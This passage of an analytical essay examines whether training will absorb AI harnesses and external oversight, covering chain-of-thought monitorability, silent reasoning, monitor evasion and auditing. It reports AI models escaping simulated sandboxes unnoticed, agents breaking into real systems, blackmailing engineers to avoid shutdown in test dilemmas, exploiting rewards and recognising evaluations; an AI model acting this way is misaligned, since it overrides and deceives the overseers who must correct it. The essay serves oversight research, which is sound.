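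One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four kinds, closing every bracket in the right order, so ([]) is valid and ([)] is not. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle on a 5-by-5 grid where the player pushes a box onto a target. Gai and colleagues also tested unfamiliar inputs, such as puzzles that tended to need longer solutions.

They used two main harnesses. In the first, the model proposes a step and a verifier estimates the model's chance of still finishing correctly. The harness undoes the step with probability

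max(ε, 1 − V(after) / V(before))

where V is the estimated chance and ε is a small minimum. If a move lowers the chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the harness undoes it 75% of the time. The second harness, A* search, keeps a list of positions it could explore. It always continues from the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and remaining distance between box and target. From there it tries only the two moves that the model rates highest.

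The same-size students never caught up. Students trained only on the records did worse than the original model without a harness, while those that started from the original model and were trained on both records and ordinary solutions performed about as well as it did. Using twenty times as many records, training for longer or changing the mix of puzzles hardly helped.

Gai and colleagues then changed the student's capacity or the difficulty of what it had to learn:

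- Larger students: they trained students with between 0.1 million and several million parameters, compared with 0.68 million for the model in the teacher. On Sokoban, the largest students overtook the backtracking teacher. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13, but no student closed it.
- A simpler harness: when a verifier spotted a wrong bracket, this harness deleted the last four brackets and let the model write them again. A same-size student reached 97.0%, compared with 94.7% for the original model and 99.6% for a teacher with a perfect verifier.
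- A longer chain of thought: on arithmetic problems with 20 operations, they trained models to write out only some of the steps before answering. Accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 steps, where the model alone matched the same model with a harness.

Gai and colleagues count the student of the simpler harness as having matched its teacher, which is fair for familiar inputs. When the frequencies of the bracket types were reversed, however, the student scored 67.7% and the teacher 87.3%. In arithmetic, the model caught up only when it wrote out almost every step, so the computation had moved from the harness into the model's written reasoning.

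Part of the gap may come from exact checking rather than computation. In the arithmetic test, a program compared each proposed step with the correct one, and the student did not have this help. But the A* harness had no such verifier, and its same-size students also fell far behind.

### The same gap in competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. In this harness, called Branching, the model writes several solutions to a problem and then merges them in groups until one remains. If it merges d solutions at a time over L levels, the number of calls is

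1 + d + d² + … + d^L

With d = 4 and L = 3, that makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls. This version solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. The students, which had to write all the attempts and the final answer in a single response, levelled off at about 36%. They kept most of the gain from small trees, but their accuracy collapsed with three-level trees while the teacher's kept rising.

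Increasing the number of trainable parameters while keeping the same model added 2.2 points. Switching to a 4-billion-parameter student raised the score above the teacher's. However, that student was probably better at mathematics to begin with, which may be part of why it passed the teacher. It may not have learned everything the harness did.

### From single links to whole paths

Gai and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a student might fail. It concerns graphs, which here are sets of points joined by one-way links. Suppose a graph has the points A to F and the links A→B, A→C, C→D, D→E and F→E. Checking one link only takes a look at the list. Finding out which points A leads to takes a search:

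1. A links to B and C.
2. B links to nothing, and C links to D.
3. D links to E.
4. E links to nothing, so the search stops.

The search reached E but not F, so a path leads from A to E and none leads from A to F.

In the theorem, the points stand for partial solutions and the links for valid next steps. The harness runs the search and queries the model about only one link at a time. With N points, it makes at most N² queries, or 36 in this example. It must also track which points it has visited and which to examine next.

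The student receives the whole graph and has to determine by itself whether a path exists. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes the whole input at once. It can find long paths in few layers by joining short ones, so that each layer doubles the length covered. Ten layers then cover paths of about 1,000 links, and 20 cover about a million. But for any fixed number of layers, some graphs have paths too long for this method.

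A standard conjecture, NL ⊄ TC⁰, implies that every other method of finding paths with a fixed-depth transformer fails too. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve while growing only polynomially with the input. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a fixed-depth transformer can't compute anything outside TC⁰. NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Finding paths is one of the hardest problems in NL, so if such a circuit could solve it, circuits of the same kind could solve every problem in NL, which would contradict the conjecture.

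The theorem also covers students that write a short chain of thought, meaning one whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For example, if the input has 1,000 symbols and the student writes a chain of 10 binary symbols, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them in parallel with two extra layers, so the chain does not take the student beyond TC⁰. A chain of 1,000 binary symbols could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms, which is too many to check this way.

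### What the theorem leaves open

Reasoning models write chains much longer than logarithmic ones. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, whereas the model in *Ring-Zero* could write over 20,000 tokens per answer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that longer chains let transformers solve problems that researchers believe lie beyond TC⁰, and that with no limit on length they can imitate any computer program. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), transformers trained to solve path problems on graphs of 5 to 35 points reached perfect accuracy at every size, using chains that grew roughly in proportion to the number of links.

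Sampling many short chains of reasoning may not always make up for the lack of a long one. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes a path problem on a network of two-way links that one long chain can solve but a vote over many short chains cannot, again assuming a conjecture about shallow circuits.

Training may not teach a network everything these results show it could compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) makes this caveat about its own theorems. For example, in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the independent researcher Harsh Patel wrote a search program that solved 71% of a set of puzzles in which symbols stand for digits, then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on written versions of the search. The model solved at most 7%. Its arithmetic was almost always right, but its decisions to keep or reject a possibility were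 right only 16% to 57% of the time. Results were just as poor across models from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters.

When Patel revealed which digit each symbol stood for, so that the model could calculate the answer directly, accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. The winners of the competition that supplied the puzzles also avoided the search. Their model memorised a catalogue of 4,205 entries and checked the candidates in it.

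A larger student therefore doesn't always close the gap, at least when it learns by imitating a search. Gai and colleagues also used imitation, which they defend as provably the best method when the student has enough capacity. DeepSeek-R1 learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to go back and try alternatives. Patel also tried reinforcement learning, presumably with far less computation, but it didn't work.

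Larger students caught up in some of the experiments, even though the theorem applies to students that get wider as the inputs get longer. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns inputs of every size, while every Sokoban puzzle had 25 squares, and a large enough network can do the whole computation for any fixed size of puzzle. For growing inputs, extra layers help more than extra width. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve the path problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, whereas a fixed-depth one would probably need an impractical width.

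The theorem also rules out only a student that is right on all graphs, so a student could still be right on nearly every graph that people care about. Absorbed procedures seem to work best on familiar inputs. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tasks such as adding as many as 25 numbers and giving the remainder after a division. They first showed the network the running totals, then removed them one by one until it answered directly. The more totals they removed, the worse the network did on inputs unlike its training data.

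Training can absorb an entire computation when the network has enough layers to carry out its sequential steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a four-layer transformer learned to tell whether 16 particular bits out of 30 contained an odd number of ones. Combining 16 bits in pairs takes four rounds, one for each layer, and the network reached 100% accuracy without writing out any intermediate steps.

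Finally, the conjecture that NL ⊄ TC⁰ could be false. Researchers had based many results about hard problems on the Exponential Time Hypothesis before AI systems refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that those results may still be true, although they no longer have proofs. If someone refuted NL ⊄ TC⁰, the gaps that Gai and colleagues measured would remain but would need another explanation.

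### Which explanations make predictions?

The computational explanation makes the most detailed predictions. It implies that a same-size student should fall further behind as the harness makes more calls, and that longer written reasoning should help it catch up. Gai and colleagues observed both effects in their experiments.

The explanation that some tasks need more computation than a single pass allows is much harder to apply when nobody knows how much a task needs. Before the Field-Time Transformer beat search-assisted programs at Hanabi, one could have argued that Hanabi was such a task. Afterwards, one could say that a single pass was enough. The explanation fits either result unless the task's requirements are measured independently. Jones's experiments in Hex are more useful for forecasting because they measure how much training can substitute for search, at least on small boards.

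The explanations from missing information, guarantees and independence predict that a model of any size will still need the component for recent facts, certainty or an outside check, respectively. A larger model that did equally well on one of these points without the component would refute the corresponding explanation. The weakness explanation mostly accounts for past cases, unless repeated removal tests show that the component's gain is shrinking.

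### When a component is cheaper to keep

Even when training could absorb a component, keeping it may cost less. Let T be the cost of training the component's work into the model, k the cost of using the component on one task, and m the extra cost per task when the model does the work itself. Over n tasks, absorbing the component saves money only if

n × (k − m) > T

If training a model to work without a harness costs $100,000, and the harness adds 5 cents per task while the trained model adds 1 cent, the training pays for itself after 2.5 million tasks. A calculator costs less per task than having the model do the arithmetic itself, so no number of tasks would justify the training. Tokenizers similarly persist because they save computation.

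A harness that uses many tokens gives developers more reason to absorb it, but it can also be harder for a model to learn from. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs. Gai and colleagues report that a harness that repeatedly merges its proofs raised its score on an olympiad test from 40.0% to 56.9%, but used about 22 times as many tokens. One record of that process is about 1.5 million tokens long, several times longer than any context they could train on.

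They therefore tried the simpler Branching harness with QED-Nano. It brought no clear improvement with five to seven calls per problem, but it did with 40. A typical 40-call record was about 1.4 million tokens long, though, too long for the model's context window of 262,000. They ran each problem only once, so they could have missed a small gain from the shorter versions.

The training cost T also recurs whenever the component's content changes, as with a price list that a company updates every week.

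## What has happened to external oversight as models improved?

External oversight means the checks that people run on an AI system from outside the model. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides these checks into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

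Much of the value of these checks comes from their independence, so a better model doesn't make them redundant the way it can make a planner redundant. But it can make them less effective, because each check depends on something that may change as models improve.

| Check | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | The model writes down the reasoning that matters, in words that others can follow |
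| Watching actions | Harmful actions look different from ordinary ones in the record |
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Harmful requests and answers resemble the examples the classifier learned from |
| Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values | Someone has access to those values, and they contain a recognisable sign of the behaviour |
| Permissions and sandboxes, which limit what a system can do and reach | The limits suit the task, and the software enforcing them has no serious faults |
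| Human approval | A person has the time and knowledge to judge each request |
| Outside audits | Auditors have enough access, and the model behaves in tests as it does in use |

### Why written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour

Most published measurements concern the chain of thought. Reasoning models learn to write long chains of thought through rewards for correct final answers, and those rewards don't require the reasoning to look good. A model that is about to exploit a flaw in a test therefore often writes that it will. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this and block the action or send it for review.

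Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI. They gave two reasons why the method can work:

- Necessity: because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, a calculation with too many successive steps has to pass through the text.
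- Propensity: models tend to write out their reasoning even on tasks they could do without it.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought gives much better assurance when the model needs to write out its reasoning to do the task. If a model can plan something harmful without writing anything, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe. Korbak and colleagues also warned that the text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, and that some serious harms may not take much reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) sorts tasks by how much a model needs its written reasoning, and reports monitoring failures even on tasks the model can't do without it.

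Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile because it depends on how developers currently train models. They expected four developments to threaten it. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift from readable English. Developers could reward or penalise the reasoning directly. Training on the final answers could also change the reasoning, since largely the same parameters produce both. New designs could let models reason in internal numbers instead of words.

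### How much can models do without writing it down?

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described reading a model's reasoning as potentially "far more effective" than watching its actions and outputs alone. Three months later, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their reasoning when asked to, which was also encouraging for oversight. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but all the models got worse when they reasoned for longer.

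That result did not last. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote the same amount, according to Forkast. OpenAI said in its safety report on Astra that the model was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, but that it had seen no evidence of Astra hiding messages in the text. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning.

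AISI published its own measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and an accompanying technical paper. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures. Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best of the models AISI had tested before solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

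*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar result with a wider set of tasks. It estimates that Astra succeeds half the time at a difficulty of probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task. The same researchers had earlier used data up to April 2026 to predict that models' time horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

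This evidence does not refute the argument from necessity, because models still need written reasoning for the longest tasks. But the argument does not include an estimate of how much models can do without written reasoning, and the range of tasks that require it is shrinking.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. All of these tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use. The technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

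### Better prediction makes written steps less necessary

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looked for the causes by measuring how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write.

Problem solving without written steps improved with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, and the text has n tokens, then

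perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(i))

Suppose a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Control over the written reasoning had different causes. Reinforcement learning could increase it, and so could training on text generated by other models.

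OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect, since a model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its steps. But they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that perplexity and silent problem solving are strongly correlated. Models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the change comes from better prediction.

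If OpenAI's finding is right, developers can't easily avoid the problem, since lower perplexity is the main thing they gain from larger models and more data. In effect, scale is absorbing some of the written steps, because the model does as well without them and costs less to run. The monitor is still needed, because someone has to check what the model does, but it has fewer written steps to work from.

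### What happens when training rewards the reasoning itself?

Korbak and colleagues warned that rewarding or penalising a model's reasoning directly could make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. They did not rule out such training, because it might also teach a model to reason more safely, and a large improvement in behaviour could be worth a small loss of monitorability.

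OpenAI accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment, found the evidence mostly reassuring. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

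Training can also push in the other direction. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) tested an objective that rewards a model for reasoning that helps predict its behaviour. It improved monitoring both for models that had become harder to monitor and for models that had not. The study distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail:

- The reasoning leaves out information needed to predict the behaviour.
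- The information is there, but people and other models can't understand it.
- The information is clear, but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion.

A better monitor can help with a wrong conclusion, but no monitor can recover information that the text doesn't contain. The researchers don't know whether the improvement would last through further training, especially as models get better at working without written steps.

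By September 2026, Tomek Korbak had joined OpenAI, and The Stack quoted him as "deeply worried" by the trend. He called monitoring written reasoning a core part of the company's safety strategy that "has no good substitute now".

### Actions and internal values

When a model's reasoning is less informative, the obvious fallback is to watch what it does. According to 凤凰网, AISI tested this by having models try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer unreleased model code-named DERWENT.

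The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI also used a pre-release version with the safeguards switched off, and simulated sandboxes of varying strength. The monitor caught almost every case that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring actions seems to remain useful where misbehaviour takes many conspicuous steps, but to have become less reliable where it doesn't.

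Probes offer another source of information because they read a model's internal activations, which exist even when it reasons without writing out its steps. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this on models that replace some or all of their written steps with lists of numbers. They gave the models mathematics problems and other questions with hints, and checked whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint.

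The kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. On some mathematics problems, for example, the right answer largely determines the reasoning that supports it. Monitoring may therefore still work without readable text, at least for simple behaviours like using a hint. But a customer who can only send requests to a company's model can't install a probe in it, and an outside auditor can do so only with the company's cooperation. Moving from text to probes would therefore leave more of the oversight to the developer.

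### What companies run around their models

Developers have been adding external checks to their strongest models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes the system that monitors its own internal use of agents:

1. Probes read the model's internal values.
2. A language model reviews the agent's work.
3. An investigative agent looks into suspicious cases.
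4. An automated investigation follows.
5. People respond.

The order presumably reflects cost, since a probe needs very little computation and can run all the time, while an investigation needs much more.

With Astra, OpenAI added a parallel system for customers that monitors all external use involving tools for misalignment, at what its safety report calls "significant compute cost". Companies remove components that cost money and add nothing, so this is some evidence that the checks still help. It is weaker evidence than a test of how much harm gets through with and without each layer, because a company may also add monitoring out of caution or to reassure customers and regulators.

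Safeguards against misuse have become harder to defeat. According to the UK government, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. They still found some weakness in every system they tested. The comparison covers all the protections together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from classifiers and how much from training the model to refuse.

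Permissions and sandboxes became more prominent after agents left their test environments and reached real systems in several incidents in the summer of 2026. Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the laboratories quickly tightened these limits but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up. Nobody has to understand the model to use a sandbox, so sandboxes are less sensitive to changes in how models reason. But people have to set them up correctly and keep loosening them to make agents useful.

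### People can't read everything

A simpler problem with human approval is that there is too much material to review. Mills quotes a researcher who examined a break-in by an OpenAI agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researcher concluded that agents generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor it without more AI. In OpenAI's internal system, people review cases only after four automated layers have filtered them. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes monitoring as a possible trigger for human review.

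This arrangement saves a lot of time, but it makes human review dependent on the monitors. If a monitor misses a case, nobody looks at it, so the two checks protect less than two independent ones would.

When people do approve each action, their approval rate alone is a poor measure of how careful they are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly those ten has an approval rate of 99%, while one who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100%. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take more than eight hours. To find out whether approval works, researchers would have to include requests they know are harmful and count how many of those the reviewers refuse.

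Stronger models don't necessarily make reviewers' individual decisions easier. A better agent may make fewer harmful requests, which saves trouble but gives reviewers less reason to stay alert. It may also take on work that reviewers don't understand well enough to judge.

### Audits depend on the model behaving normally

A pre-release audit is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it will in use. 凤凰网 reports that in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is present. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but its good results are harder to interpret.

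Disclosure about monitorability has improved. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate how monitorable their models are and publish the results. The EU's code of practice turns this request into a report to the EU's AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). OpenAI has published its unfavourable results for Astra, and Google has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

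### Can training make the model behave well without checks?

If a model behaved well in every situation, monitors would have nothing to catch. Developers have tried to get closer to this by training models to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so at Anthropic. The tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers mostly used older models whose initial training came before the tests were public, so the data from that training couldn't have included descriptions of the tests.

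The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three such tests, after training on different examples.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of its ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
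| The model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples of good behaviour alone, and improved much more when the examples also explained the reasons for it. The advice examples, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, were the most efficient even though they resembled the tests least. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave), the rate rose to 19%.

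Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained this way had the best overall misbehaviour score on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without a corresponding improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

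In another experiment, training on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which such documents they had been trained on first. A developer therefore can't infer a model's values from its training examples of good behaviour alone.

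Even the newer methods have limits. Models that learned the constitution from documents still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and so did Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also used a limited set of tests to measure success and ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's smaller models. They wrote that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards, and that Anthropic's audits could not yet rule out catastrophic actions in untested situations. They recommended "proactive and aggressive monitoring during training" alongside the new methods.

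They also describe how training can make oversight worse. If developers train a model on the same kind of dilemma that auditors use, the model passes the audit and the auditors lose a warning sign, even though the underlying problem may remain.

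## Does the record predict that external oversight will survive?

In May 2026, Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, predicted that almost all of today's harness code would "dissolve into the next generation of models". Lee's definition of a harness includes guardrails, such as lists of allowed tools and steps that need approval. Together, the prediction and the definition suggest a pessimistic argument:

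1. As models improve, training tends to absorb the external components around them.
2. External oversight consists of external components.
3. Therefore, as models improve, training will absorb oversight or developers will drop it.

Lee accepts part of this. An external limit can be no better than the thinking of the people who wrote it, so Lee wants training to shape behaviour instead: "The fence moves from outside the model to inside the model." But Lee also wants any agent that works on real systems to have a short list of allowed tools, restricted credentials, approval for changes, an audit log and a kill switch.

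### The two premises

The first premise is too general. Object detectors no longer need non-maximum suppression, and GLM 5.2 did better in Kaggle competitions without hand-written search rules. But chess programs still search, agents still use calculators and document indexes, and proof checkers have become more important. Training mostly absorbed components whose work the model could learn to do about as efficiently.

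If the first premise covers only those components, the second has to be that oversight is one of them. This is true of some oversight, such as review for coding mistakes, which will find fewer as agents get better at coding. It isn't true of all oversight. A model can learn not to delete a customer's database, but that doesn't give the customer evidence that it won't.

### Performance and assurance

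The main objection is that engineers kept or dropped most components because of their effect on performance, whereas people keep oversight mainly for assurance, meaning good grounds for confidence that a system won't cause serious harm. A planner that no longer raises an agent's score has lost its purpose, but a list of allowed commands may still be useful even if it never raised the score.

To show that a model had absorbed its oversight, someone would have to show that it causes no more harm without the checks. This is hard when harm is rare. If a model causes harm in a share p of tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n tasks is

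(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no harmful tasks among n falls to 5% when the rate of harmful tasks, p, is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tasks with no harmful ones. The tasks would have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does outside tests. Someone would also have to check for harm without relying on the model's own reports, so even testing whether external oversight can be removed would require external oversight.

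A check that moves into the model also stops being independent. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and a separate monitor misses 10% of these attempts. Harm then gets through in one task out of 10,000. If the model judges its own actions instead, the mistaken belief that led to an action can also lead the model to approve it. Training may still make harmful attempts rarer, but there is no independent check on those that remain. A separate monitor also loses some of its advantage when it makes the same errors as the agent.

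### What checking costs

The objection refutes the argument, but the argument's conclusion could still be true. Checks take time and money, and a company may drop one that works if competitors don't have it and nothing requires the company to keep it.

Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made this economic case a decade ago. If a person accounts for half the time that a trading program takes to reach a decision, no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. Removing the person becomes more attractive as the program gets faster. If a task takes w seconds of work and c seconds of checking, removing the check speeds it up by a factor of

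(w + c) / w = 1 + c/w

Suppose an agent works for 90 seconds and a person needs 10 seconds to approve the result. Removing the approval would make the process 11% faster. If a new agent does the same work in 9 seconds, removing the approval would make the process more than twice as fast. An automatic monitor that takes a tenth of a second would slow the new agent by only about 1%. Competition therefore threatens human approval much more than automatic checks.

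Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs, shows how a human reviewer can lose their value. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program did most of the playing and people picked among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. People now mainly prepare openings.

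Removing the human from chess risks only weaker play, because a bad move harms nobody and the result is soon clear. A bank, by contrast, might reasonably keep a reviewer who slows payments and sometimes rejects good ones, if the reviewer also stops a rare disastrous transfer.

A company can also keep a check in name only. Gwern cites signs that the people who oversaw US military drones were becoming rubber stamps because of their workload.

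### Do the famous cases give a base rate?

Another objection is that people chose the well-known cases after seeing how they turned out. Suppose someone lists 20 components and finds that training absorbed 15 of them, or 75%. If 30 others persisted but nobody wrote about them, the true share is 15 out of 50, or 30%. Compilers and file systems seldom appear on such lists because hardly anyone expected models to replace them.

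The share also depends on how one divides a system into parts. In object detection, four components disappeared, or one if the whole pipeline counts as a single component.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* points out a further bias in the record, which is that Sutton's examples come from fields where success is easy to measure. A chess program wins or loses, and a transcript either matches the recording or doesn't. Many organisations can't define their goals this clearly. Success is also hard to define for much oversight, which has to catch harms that are rare or that nobody has thought of. This gives a model less to learn from in training, so progress in chess is weak evidence of how soon a model could do without oversight.

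The objection rules out forecasts such as "three quarters of components disappear, so oversight probably will too". It is weaker against removal tests, which can show why a particular component helped, although researchers also choose which components to test.

A list written before the outcomes were known would give a better base rate, and Lee's essay is a start. Lee names visual workflow builders, tool wrappers, separate planners, memory systems and elaborate teams of agents as parts that are disappearing, and expects training data, test environments and evaluations to last. Someone could score this list in a few years. Brilliantov and colleagues' Kaggle experiments already support Lee's claim about teams of agents, at least for strong models.

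### What Gwern and Drexler got right

Two older forecasts about agents are easier to judge. Gwern was responding to the idea that AI could remain a tool that gives people information and leaves them to act, as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive. Gwern predicted that agents would win out over tools because they would save the cost of having people carry out every step and would also be more intelligent. Gwern argued that a system will learn and reason better if it can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which outside resources to use.

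Most of this has come true. Current agents decide when to search, run code and stop. The second reason also fits the Kaggle experiments, in which access to a coding environment made the largest difference.

Some details turned out differently than Gwern expected. He predicted that networks designed by learning algorithms would beat hand-designed ones, but people still chose the structure of Chessformer and the Field-Time Transformer. Language models also learn much of what they know by predicting existing text, before reinforcement learning teaches them to act. That is compatible with Gwern's remark that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

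Gwern acknowledged that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow the move to agents. So far, companies have given agents much more freedom to act but have also added automated monitoring.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals. It proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each provide a service and the collection as a whole is general. In his 2018 EA Global talk, Drexler said that in this picture "agents are not central, they are products".

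Companies sell AI largely as services, and many systems divide work into bounded roles. Anthropic's coding system has a planner and an evaluator, and OpenAI uses separate models to monitor its agents. But one general model can now fill most of these roles when given different instructions, and general agents have become a central product.

A collection of different systems would have given oversight some independence automatically. When the same model plans, acts and reviews, developers have to create that independence through separate permissions, different monitors or outside auditors.

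### Driverless cars still check their plans

Driverless cars are a useful test because companies have strong reasons both to simplify the software and to prevent accidents. Waymo began as Google's self-driving project in 2009. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's early cars used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to recognise green lights, and that the company has gradually moved to fewer, larger models.

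Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the newer design:

1. One part of the model combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.
2. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead.
3. A third part uses both to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.
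4. A separate layer on board checks the proposed paths.

The first three parts are too large to run in a car, so Waymo distils them into smaller models. A learned model now does the planning, but the safety check remains.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the separate checking layer "non-negotiable". The layer compares every path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path would break a limit or risk a collision. It is "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning, among other techniques, so the check has persisted but a learned module now does at least part of it.

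Waymo describes the layer as independent, but its 2025 post suggests that it is not fully so. The main model produces signals for the layer's check, along with a list of the objects the model has recognised. If the model misses a cyclist, a check that relied only on that list would miss the cyclist too. Neither post explains how much the layer can detect without the main model.

A driving model that lists the objects it detects gives a checking program much more to work with than one that passes on only its internal numbers. Waymo trains the whole model together but still makes it output objects and road features in a form that other programs can check. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they decide how much to protect readable reasoning.

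Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on "end-to-end" networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy contrasts this approach with systems that separate perception, planning and control. Another program could still check an end-to-end network's commands, so we can't tell from the design alone whether these companies have dropped that check.

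Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since strict standards favour the company with the most driverless experience. Its posts show that it still considers the checking layer worth keeping, but they don't give crash rates with and without the layer or report how often it intervenes, so they don't establish how many accidents it prevents.

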